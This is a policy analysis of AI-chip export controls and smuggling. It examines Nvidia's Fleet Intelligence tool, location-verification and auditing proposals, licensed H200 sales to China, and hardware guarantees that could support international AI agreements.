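The written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more careful. In it, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Customers Nvidia trusted could still have diverted a great many chips without contradicting that statement. The wording also suits a company whose liability depends on what it knew. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed, the cloud company in the new Super Micro indictment, was diverting chips, and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

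Huang also told the senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the same software as a way to keep data centres running. Each description suited its audience, so neither is good evidence of why Nvidia built the tool. The senators wanted to know what Nvidia had done about smuggling, whereas in December 2025 Nvidia was hoping to sell H200s to Chinese companies, which were unlikely to welcome an anti-smuggling tool.

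### China's questions and the case for resisting a duty

According to Free Malaysia Today, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025 because of American calls for location verification. The regulator asked whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and published a statement arguing that both were bad ideas.

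Location verification requires neither, as Transformer noted. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily check that they are absent, and a US law requiring tracking would make Nvidia's assurances harder to believe.

Fleet Intelligence looks like a product designed with this suspicion in mind. Customers install the software themselves, and it sends information out without taking instructions. When Nvidia announced it, the company repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The agent's public source code should reassure some customers, but it doesn't let them inspect Nvidia's servers or the firmware inside the chip, the parts that would most worry a wary government.

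Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in China, which provided $17 billion of its revenue, or 13 per cent of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia could tell a nervous customer to leave the software off as long as it was optional, but not if a legal duty relied on signals from the chip. Such a duty would apply to every American chip designer, so Nvidia wouldn't lose customers to AMD over it, but it might lose some to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025 Transformer judged those suppliers to be far behind in quality and scale, which limits the risk for now.

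Smuggling, by contrast, doesn't directly reduce Nvidia's sales, because the company receives the same price for a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shenzhen. But Nvidia has warned investors that breaking export rules could lead to fines, criminal penalties and damage to its reputation. Those risks probably seemed remote in early 2025, but they can't have in November 2026, when Huang had briefly lost the chief executive's job and two congressional committees were asking questions.

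Nvidia may also have worried about what would come after location checks. Foster's original plan, which Reuters described in May 2025, would have stopped chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. In the interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster promised a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. Fear of such a system would give Nvidia a reason to oppose location checks even if they would cost it almost nothing.

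The new requirement may have made a law that imposes a similar duty on all suppliers more attractive to Nvidia. Without such a law, a foreign neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can look for another American supplier that doesn't require anything similar. Nvidia has not publicly supported such a law. In its November announcement, it supported legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but on smuggling it offered only to work with Congress and the administration.

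### Smugglers and optional software

A buyer who means to smuggle chips won't install software that reports the chips' location. TechSpot made a similar objection when Nvidia announced the tool as an opt-in service. A buyer who did install the software could remove it or disconnect the servers before shipping them to China.

BIS could still learn something from the chips that don't report, but only if nearly all honest owners took part. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that location verification would let BIS separate chips that were very likely still in the right place from those that needed investigation. Suppose smugglers have taken 50,000 of a million exported chips, and none of those report. If 10 per cent of honest owners' chips report, 905,000 chips don't, and fewer than 6 per cent of those are smuggled, barely more than the 5 per cent in a random sample. If 95 per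 cent of honest owners' chips report, only 97,500 chips don't, and about half of those are smuggled.

Fleet Intelligence is probably much closer to the first case. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia hasn't said how many of them are abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 600,000 H100s.

The requirement for foreign neoclouds should raise the share of chips that report in an important group, which presumably includes companies like Megaspeed. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying that company. That would be a serious threat to a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but it would do little to deter a front company that plans to place one large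 order and disappear.

A front company could also avoid the requirement by claiming to be some other kind of business. Many buyers get their servers through distributors and resellers and may have no contract with Nvidia, so each seller would have to pass the condition on to the next buyer. A neocloud could comply for half of its servers while diverting the rest. Catching this would require comparing the serial numbers of the chips that report with those of the chips the company bought. Nvidia and the server builders are well placed to do this because they have the shipping records. BIS would be wise to get the results directly from Nvidia, since customers can download their own reports and a dishonest customer might edit them before handing them over.

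Export licences might give buyers a stronger reason to take part. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, where BIS's November rule has added a layer of compliance. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to implement the software would help to get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". BIS could make Fleet Intelligence, or an equivalent, a condition of the licence. It could then refuse further licences to any buyer whose chips never reported.

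## Tracking companies, paid auditors and grant-makers

Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, so it is unclear whether anyone else could make money checking on exported AI chips. Several technology firms hope to, and two researchers have proposed an industry of private auditors paid by importers. Based on published cost estimates, a system covering one to five million chips would bring these businesses roughly $5 million to $25 million a year. That is enough to run existing checks, but probably not to develop difficult new hardware.

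### Six companies that want the bill to pass

In June 2026, six companies, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which summarises an NBC News report, they argued that better verification would make buyers and sellers more confident that they were obeying the rules, which they expected to lead to faster export approvals, larger deals and access to more markets. The bill's sponsors had already made much the same argument. OECD's machine-written summary of the letter, *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China*, has a misleading title, since the main American chip trade association opposed the bill and Fortaegis is Dutch.

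GeoComply's product is the closest to what the bill describes. The company specialises in locating devices, and its technology is on more than 200 million of them, according to *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper it wrote with the American Security Fund, a non-profit. On its product page, *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply offers ping-based checks that would establish which jurisdiction a chip is in and flag attempts to disguise its location. Visitors can book a demonstration, but GeoComply names no customer for the service there and mentions no test on AI chips.

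GeoComply's experience with phones and laptops is only partly relevant, because satellites can usually locate those devices but not AI chips in data centres. ASF and GeoComply say a well-designed system would cope with network delays, but they report no measurements. They also say nobody can make a chip look closer to a server than it is. IAPS accepts that a skilled, well-funded opponent might be able to.

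ASF and GeoComply predicted in a February 2026 paper that location verification would probably be the main method under the bill, although exporters could choose inspections. GeoComply would gain most if Commerce required pings and wanted an independent company to run the servers. If Commerce let chip designers do the verification, GeoComply would have to compete with Nvidia, which charges nothing and controls the keys. Nvidia may not need outside help if Bill Foster's account in Newsroom America is right.

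Financial sanctions are GeoComply's best evidence that regulation can create a market. The Treasury office that enforces them recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. ASF and GeoComply say that US authorities have imposed billions of dollars in fines over five years for serving such people. If those fines persuaded companies to buy location checks, BIS might also be able to create demand without a detailed technical rule. But an online exchange can refuse to serve customers who hide their location, whereas a chip that Nvidia has already sold keeps working even if it doesn't respond to a location check.

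Chip factories normally print the same pattern on every chip from a template called a mask. Multibeam, a Californian company, makes machines that draw the pattern with electron beams instead of using a mask, so each chip can have a different one. Multibeam's *Security Lithography* proposes using these machines to write a unique identity into each chip, which a secure database could link to the chip's records. The identity might help an inspector recognise a replica, but it wouldn't show where the real chip had gone, and it can't be added to existing H100s. Multibeam would benefit if the factories that make AI chips bought its machines, but Nvidia has little reason to ask them to, because its chips already contain an identifying key.

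Fortaegis, based in Amsterdam, also works on chip identity. It uses the tiny imperfections that manufacturing leaves in every chip as a fingerprint (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch chip‑security company Fortaegis partners with TNO*). In July 2025 it planned to sell its first products, based on chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture, by early 2026, and to have custom high-performance chips by 2028. The Dutch research institute TNO invested in the company that month, having already helped to build its software and evaluated its technology. TNO (2025) describes tests of Fortaegis's own chip, which do not show whether the method works on Nvidia's chips.

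The Chip Security Act's first requirements would probably come too early for Fortaegis's custom chips, though the optional later ones would suit the company's schedule better. American smuggling cases also had little to do with TNO's investment. When TNO announced it, it stressed the strategic autonomy of the Netherlands and Europe, and planned joint work on networks and on ways to train AI without pooling data.

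Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops location verification for AI chips, probably has more at stake than GeoComply in Commerce's decision. If an annual audit is enough to satisfy the rule, GeoComply can return to its other customers, but Lucid has built its main product around AI chips and may not survive until the rule is revised.

The letter is weak evidence of demand, because signing it required almost nothing of the companies and all of them could profit from the bill. It does suggest that Commerce would have several suppliers to choose from if it wanted an alternative to Nvidia. But the three products described here do different jobs, and a buyer who needed to know whether a chip was in Malaysia could use only GeoComply's.

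### Auditors whom importers would pay

An auditing firm could start work sooner than a technology company, because it can begin by sending people to data centres. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that BIS require importers of certain goods to hire an accredited private firm, which they call an export auditor. The system would work as follows:

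1. BIS accredits auditing firms and approves each firm's plan for checking the goods.
2. An importer chooses an accredited firm and pays it.
3. The auditor visits at random times, checks that the number of servers matches expectations and picks a few to examine closely. It can also develop cheaper methods.
4. If the auditor finds evidence of a violation, it reports to BIS. If it fails to carry out its plan, BIS can penalise it.

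BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or it could let buyers who hire an auditor import certain chips without a licence. The second option would probably be more popular, because the audit would spare importers a licence application. A locally owned data-centre company in Malaysia, where BIS's November rule requires a licence for advanced chips, might be willing to pay a few dollars a chip to avoid the wait.

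Aarne and Grunewald suggest that the large accounting firms could apply for accreditation, as could manufacturers, new specialist firms, and companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, which already inspect and certify goods around the world. They estimate that BIS would need about three people for two to five months to start the programme, then six to 14 people to run it, though they call these figures highly uncertain. They think BIS could manage this with its current resources, so the scheme might not have to wait for Congress. By the summer of 2026, however, there was still no accreditation system, as Avellar and Grunewald noted, and so no auditing business to measure.

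The obvious weakness is that the importer chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor with a reputation for finding missing chips might lose customers to one that found fewer. BIS's power to penalise bad auditors would help only if BIS could recognise a bad audit, and an audit that misses a diversion looks like an audit of an honest site until somebody discovers the diversion. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to importers, or by sending its own officers to repeat a small sample of the visits. Either would give BIS more of the work that the proposal is meant to spare it.

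### Checking the price of an audit

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditors would need to make about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. At that rate they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that they visited sites with more chips more often. The cost would be about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip, which Aarne and Grunewald put at about 0.005 per cent of the purchase price. From these two figures one can work out the price they assumed:

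$2.5 million ÷ 0.00005 = $50 billion for a million chips, or $50,000 a chip

A price of $50,000 a chip matches an eight-chip server that costs $400,000, though it may be a little high for a chip on its own. At $30,000 a chip, each year's audits would cost about 0.008 per cent of the price, which is still negligible. Over a five-year working life, the audits would cost $12.50 a chip, or 0.025 per cent of a $50,000 price.

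Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so the estimate works out to just under $3,000 each. That seems low for flying a specialist to another country, but a firm with staff nearby might manage it. Aarne and Grunewald treat their figure as an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods. But it could be too low if a thorough visit, in which the auditor switches on machines and has the chips sign challenges, takes several people two days. Even at $10,000 a visit, the total would be $8.4 million, or $8.40 a chip.

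The 95 per cent figure depends on how the chips are spread out. In a simple model, auditors choose each site at random, with a probability proportional to the number of chips there. They make 420 visits in six months, so the chance that they visit a site at least once is:

1 − (1 − the site's share of all chips)^420

If there are a million chips in total, a site with 7,100 of them has a 95 per cent chance of a visit. A site with 1,000 has a 34 per cent chance, and a site with 100 has a 4 per cent chance. Auditors could do better by planning their visits, since 420 visits could cover 420 different sites.

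The overall estimate could still be right, because a chip picked at random is likely to be in one of the largest data centres. But smugglers who knew that auditors concentrated on large sites could divide their purchases among dozens of small front companies. BIS would then have to require more visits to small or new buyers, which would raise the cost per chip. The extra cost might be worth paying, since front companies are the buyers that BIS most needs to check.

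The model also assumes that a visit to the right site reveals the diversion, but dummy servers could defeat a careless auditor. An inspection can also come too early. ASF and GeoComply cite a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used thousands of banned Blackwell chips. Smugglers reportedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited until server companies had inspected them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Repeated visits at random times would have had a better chance of preventing this, because the chips would have been missing at any visit after their removal.

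Two million chips would need 1,680 audits a year, and BIS now carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Private auditors could therefore more than double the total number of checks without BIS hiring hundreds of inspectors, at a cost chip buyers would barely notice.

Auditors might also buy verification technology to save on travel. If pings let an auditor skip half its visits, it would save $1.25 million a year for every million chips, and it would pay no more than that for the pings. The higher published estimate for landmark servers is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so auditors would need between two and ten million chips under audit to cover the cost of a shared network. The lower estimate is a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which they could justify with fewer than a million chips.

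### A grant call with more than one purpose

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, offered money for chip verification before any of the six companies signed the letter. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* closed in June 2025, and Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware that helps verify or enforce a rule. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Longview named three uses for such mechanisms: enforcing export controls, protecting AI models from theft and verifying international agreements on AI.

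One of the proposed projects would mainly help with export controls. Longview Philanthropy wanted a full prototype of ping-based location checks, accurate to between 100 and 500 km. A first prototype already existed, but it depended on the server's ordinary processor being trustworthy, so Longview wanted researchers to have the AI chip sign its own replies or to secure the connection between the chip and the processor. It preferred applicants who would publish their code or who could offer location checks to chip owners as a service, much like the one GeoComply advertises.

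Longview was also interested in sensors that measure a chip's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. An inspector might use these measurements to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running a finished one. This would be useful for an agreement to limit training, but it wouldn't help BIS find a chip that had left Malaysia. Another proposal was chips that slow down unless they receive a valid digital licence. Combined with a location check, the licensing system could enforce export controls automatically by refusing licences to chips in restricted countries.

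The largest overlap is in security. Longview offered to pay teams to attack functions that many mechanisms rely on, such as storing secret keys and checking a chip's software at startup. If an attacker can copy a chip's key, neither BIS nor a foreign inspector can trust the chip's signature. Longview also wanted tamper-resistant enclosures for Nvidia's existing chips. It aimed these defences at opponents who would cheat but badly want to avoid being caught, such as many smugglers and perhaps some governments that have signed an agreement.

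Smuggling was probably not what persuaded Longview to spend the money. Longview planned to judge proposals by how much they could reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and it discussed an arms race between the United States and China at length. It would probably have funded some of this work even if no chips had been smuggled.

Export controls did influence what Longview asked for. To support the location project, Longview cited the provision on ping times in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The rule therefore helped shape a research programme without making any company buy anything. This influence is fragile, because researchers who chose a project with that rule in mind may have lost the user they expected.

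Longview also invited proposals to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, and named DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a possible host. This suggests Longview thought the problem was too big for its own grants.

According to Semiconductor Digest, Multibeam has developed its chip identities under a US government contract intended to stop counterfeiting, and a separate $38 million Defense Department contract pays it to pattern whole wafers without masks. The $38 million is for a manufacturing technique, so it shouldn't be counted as spending on chip verification. The counterfeiting contract is more relevant, because a way to prove that a chip is genuine is also useful against smugglers. But that contract is evidence of the Defense Department's concern about fake parts, and the work didn't depend on export enforcement.

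The Chip Security Act could lead to more public support. Huizenga's June amendment would have Commerce "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt chip security mechanisms. No money is set aside for this, but Commerce could offer faster licensing instead, which might be worth more to a chip company than a small grant.

### What a market of this size could pay for

The table compares the annual costs of landmark servers and audits, using the higher published estimate for the servers. The five-million-chip case is an illustration and assumes the same servers could handle the extra chips.

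| Annual cost | One million chips | Five million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million | $2.5 million to $12.5 million |
| Audits | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Both | $5 million to $15 million | $15 million to $25 million |

Adding the two may give too high a total, because exporters might use only one of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings first and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong, which would reduce the number of visits. But the table leaves out the software that exporters use to search company records for links to banned buyers. Exporters would need this software however they located chips, and its suppliers may well earn more from export enforcement than GeoComply does.

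These figures are also costs, and companies could charge more than that. A buyer who paid $50,000 for a chip might accept a yearly fee of $50, which would raise $50 million a year for every million chips. A single approved supplier could perhaps charge that much, but competing auditors would find it harder, especially if Nvidia offered a free product.

If the companies spent 15 per cent of their revenue of $5 million to $25 million on research, they would spend between $750,000 and $3.75 million a year, or about $2 million to $11 million over three years. That is almost exactly what Longview offered in a single call. The money could pay for a better ping system, more accurate maps of network delays and software to sort false alarms. These improvements are worthwhile, and companies would have good reason to make them because they lower the cost of each check.

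Harder research, such as developing flexible, tamper-resistant hardware, would be a large risk for a tracking company with a few million dollars for research. Longview suggested $2 million to $10 million just to start an organisation that would build such hardware, and warned that the design would take many person-years to build and secure. The company would also have trouble selling the result, since Commerce might never require anything so strong and Nvidia would have to agree to use it.

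Nvidia could afford the work. A million chips at $50,000 each bring in $50 billion. A tenth of 1 per cent of that is $50 million, which is more than Multibeam's Defense Department contract and at least five times what Longview offered. If BIS allowed sales to certain countries only for chips with stronger protection, Nvidia would have an excellent reason to pay for the research. Its incentive would then depend far more on the value of those sales than on the size of the verification market. For now, neither BIS nor the June amendment makes any sale depend on such research.

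## Licensed H200 sales to China and demand when controls loosen

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China. The Justice Department announced the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case the same day. Legal sales could weaken the demand for verification tools, because companies that can buy the chip lawfully have little reason to buy it from smugglers. But the government also attached conditions to the sales, and enforcing them requires checking that buyers comply.

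### How the government opened the trade

Trump announced that the US government would take a 25 per cent fee on the sales, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 turned the fee into a tariff on chips entering the United States, and BIS's new licensing rule took effect the next day. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the tariff can be collected only if the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS has effectively closed the direct route, because applications to send the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

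Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires an exporter to make nine certifications to get a case-by-case review. The table lists the main ones, with an assessment of whether a ping-based location check would help BIS test them.

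| Condition | Evidence BIS asks for | Would a ping help? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than declared | Tests by an independent US laboratory before export | No |
| China gets no more than half the computing power that US customers have bought in the same product | The exporter's shipment figures | No |
| American orders suffer no delay | Supporting data from the exporter | No |
| No military or blacklisted users, including remote ones | The exporter's confirmation and the buyer's screening procedures | Only if the chip moved far away |
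| BIS knows of remote customers from China and seven other countries | A list from the exporter | No |
| The buyer's site is secure | A description of its physical security | Hardly |

None of the nine certifications requires location verification. BIS promises to confirm them routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", so it could ask a buyer to answer pings, but the rule doesn't require BIS to do so.

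The omission makes sense for chips going to China. A licensed H200 may already be in Shenzhen, and BIS worries that it will end up with a military laboratory across town, a move too short for a ping to detect. The rule also forbids cloud companies to pass on the weights (the learned numbers) of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, and no location check could detect a breach of that ban.

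Licensed sales make chip identity more important. When BIS allowed almost no H200s into China, finding one there was good evidence of smuggling. Now an investigator would need to know whether that chip was licensed. Attestation could establish this if BIS kept a list of licensed chips. The laboratories could help compile the list because they receive every shipment, but the rule lets them test only a sample and doesn't require them to register each chip.

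### A small market for private checkers

The laboratory tests are the clearest case of looser controls creating paid verification work. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can withdraw the laboratory's approval at any time. Its role resembles that of the proposed export auditors, except that the laboratory finishes its work before the chip leaves the country. The tests can catch a chip more powerful than the licence allows, but they can't show where the chip goes afterwards.

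BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year and about 28 hours of paperwork across all applicants. The estimates cover paperwork rather than enforcement work, but they hardly suggest a large new monitoring programme.

### Beijing keeps most of the chips out

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China began admitting some under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

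This made it difficult for Chinese companies to decide where to put the chips. BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications when a Chinese-owned company wants to use them in a country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong suits both governments better because it is outside the mainland but counts as China under US export rules. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

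That stockpile is larger than Tavenner's figure for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. A register of exported chips would resolve the discrepancy, but pings would not, because chips in storage don't respond to them.

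On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Feldgoise thinks Beijing had already refused most deliveries because it wants to build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At the start of December, BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia wasn't making any.

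### The argument that looser controls destroy demand

In 2025, before the H200 decision, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that it might not care for much longer. The historian Chris Miller saw the White House giving more weight to American chip companies' market share. If officials are content for China to have the chips, they have no reason to pay for a system to track them.

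The economic argument is that licensed sales reduce the reward for smuggling. Suppose an H200 costs $30,000 and Nvidia passes on the whole tariff, so a licensed Chinese buyer pays $37,500. That buyer has no reason to pay a smuggler more than $37,500 for the same chip, and probably wants a discount for the legal risk. The smuggler can still charge more to companies that can't get a licence, such as military suppliers, but has lost the largest and richest customers.

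Legal H200 sales do less to reduce demand for better chips. Miller pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips remained banned and were far ahead of anything China could make. A company trying to match the leading American AI developers might buy every H200 it could get and still pay a smuggler for Blackwells.

### The argument that licensed trade needs more checking

Morrison Foerster expects the opposite effect. The law firm argues that more licensed trade takes more resources to monitor, and that a government willing to license some exports will put more pressure on people who bypass the licensing system. It also notes that successive administrations have prioritized enforcing the AI chip controls, even as the rules have changed.

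The first part is plausible but depends on BIS doing the monitoring. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster. An agency in a hurry to approve exports may be satisfied with a buyer's description of its own security.

The H200 decision doesn't support the claim that location verification would let officials approve exports they would otherwise refuse. Supporters of verification make this claim, and the tracking companies told Congress much the same. But the administration opened sales to China, the most sensitive destination, without asking for a location check, because it had decided that the sales were good for American industry. A location check also wouldn't reassure an official who thinks China should not have the chips at all.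 The claim is more convincing for countries such as Malaysia, where American officials are happy for local companies to have the chips but fear that the chips will be sent elsewhere.

### What happened in 2026

Smuggling continued after the H200 decision, as both BIS's head of enforcement and Nvidia's chief executive told Congress. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by late November federal investigators were looking into whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips, but didn't say what the signs were. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said such training may have taken place in data centres outside China, in which case the chips weren't necessarily smuggled.

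This record is evidence that loosening controls once would not end the demand for enforcement. But it is a poor test of whether legal chips drive out smuggled ones, because Beijing let in so few legal chips and many of the shipments in the 2026 prosecutions took place before the rule changed. If China had admitted a million H200s in the spring, the trade in smuggled ones might well have collapsed.

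Chinese companies also had a way to get banned chips without smugglers. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, and some exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

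The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence just as its parent does. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this merely clarified requirements in place since 2023. The guidance lets genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already have until BIS decides otherwise.

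The loophole for Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China may have been as important as smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relays a claim that subsidiaries used it to acquire hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It suggests that these purchases could explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia while authorities were cracking down on smugglers. If so, buyers had switched to a route that was easier than smuggling and looked legal.

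A location check would have found all those chips in Malaysia, where the paperwork listed them. BIS needed to know who owned the buyers, and it used a one-page document to close the gap that let companies buy through subsidiaries. This may still increase demand for location checks, because a company that can no longer buy through its subsidiary might go back to smugglers. It might also set up a front company with a local owner, in which case better ownership records would be more useful than location checks.

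BIS tightened the rules again in November with its controls on remote access. Data centres that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, Technopolis News reported. Nvidia's H200 sales reached only $2.4 billion in their best quarter. Within a year, the administration had tightened controls on a much larger trade than the one it had loosened, mostly by requiring checks on customers.

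### An 18-month pause on the best chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which is due to go into the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would make part of the policy harder to reverse. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says it would put the administration's own restrictions into law. The act would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries Banks's announcement. An earlier version set the ban at two years, according to a news report on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) page.

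For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. The department could not give blanket approvals. Faisal reported that Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence.

The ban would suit ping-based checks, because any Blackwell chip exported to China would be there illegally. Smugglers would also have a strong incentive throughout the ban, because no Chinese company could get a licence for a Blackwell. The certifications for lesser chips would create more demand for information about customers, but the department could base them on the same exporter statements it accepts now, unless Congress required better evidence.

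The timing is less helpful to tool developers. If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the ban would run until the end of June 2028. The Chip Security Act's final rule would be due by the end of 2027, so the two would overlap for only about six months. Any stronger mechanisms under that Act could arrive as late as the end of 2030, two and a half years after the ban expired. Sales would not resume automatically, since BIS could keep refusing licences and Congress could extend the ban, but developers can't count on either.

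### How much one administration could undo

BIS put the H200 policy into force 38 days after Trump announced it. The export-control law let BIS skip the usual notice and public comment, so a later administration could extend the policy to Blackwells or cancel it about as quickly. A company that needs three years to develop a tamper-resistant chip therefore risks having its main customer's policy change several times before the product is ready.

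The demand is more durable than that speed suggests. Both administrations since 2022 have restricted the most advanced chips, and the current one tightened its rules on subsidiaries and remote access in the same year it allowed H200 sales. Both parties in Congress support new restrictions. Some form of enforcement will probably outlast the next change of policy, and spending on investigators and customer checks seems fairly likely to continue.

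Demand for location checks is more exposed to looser controls, because it depends on which chips are barred from export to China. The Chip Security Act would keep the checks legally required after a change of president. But if a future administration licensed Blackwells for general sale in China, there would be far fewer smuggled chips to find, even though companies might still have to run the checks.

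## Whether export-control tools could serve an international agreement

US policy on chip sales can change in a few weeks, so a company that builds verification tools would be safer with a second customer. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could be that customer, because each would want to check the others' chips. Avellar and Grunewald think export controls let the United States try out checks that such an agreement might later need. Their view is much easier to defend than the claim that a tool that works on smugglers will also work on a foreign government.

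### What could carry over

Practical experience from enforcing export controls might be as useful to an international agreement as the technology. Avellar and Grunewald borrow several ideas from arms inspections, such as the sealed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material, and the remote-controlled cameras that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. If auditors put similar cameras in Malaysian data centres, they would find out how often the cameras broke and how much intrusion the owners would accept. It would be better to learn this during a dispute over an export licence than during a dispute between nuclear powers.

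An agreement would also have to define which chips it covered, and BIS has been working on that since 2022. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on secure AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite BIS's October 2023 definition as evidence that a workable definition is possible. They argue that it covered the right chips because buyers who had been getting around the rules legally turned to smuggling. This is only partly right, since Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the same limits.

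At the start of an agreement, governments would need a census of existing chips. Aarne and Petrie would base it on chip makers' records and any government registers, and they note that export controls already require many owners to keep records. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce register exported chips. If Commerce did so, the census could start with those records for chips outside the United States.

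### A sealed box around the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how export controls could lead to hardware that rival governments trust. In their design, flexHEG, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record what the AI chip did and sign statements about it.

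Suppose an agreement capped the number of operations anyone could use to train a model. The guarantee processors in a data centre would each count their own chip's operations, combine the counts over encrypted links and sign a statement that the total was below the cap. A foreign inspector could check the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a sensor would trigger deletion of the secret key, so that chip could no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

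FlexHEGs could enforce rules as well as verify compliance with them. For example, a guarantee processor could refuse to start a large training run until several governments had approved it. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a version that only verified compliance, because it would give them no new power to switch off anyone's chips.

Petrie and colleagues sketch a path to this hardware:

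1. Companies that want to protect their models from theft buy chips with better encryption and attestation. Nvidia already sells some.
2. The US government requires stronger versions in data centres that receive exported chips in countries it only partly trusts.
3. After a serious AI incident, or for fear of one, the major governments agree on limits and extend the hardware to their own leading developers.
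4. An international body examines the design and eventually replaces it with a better one that all sides accept.

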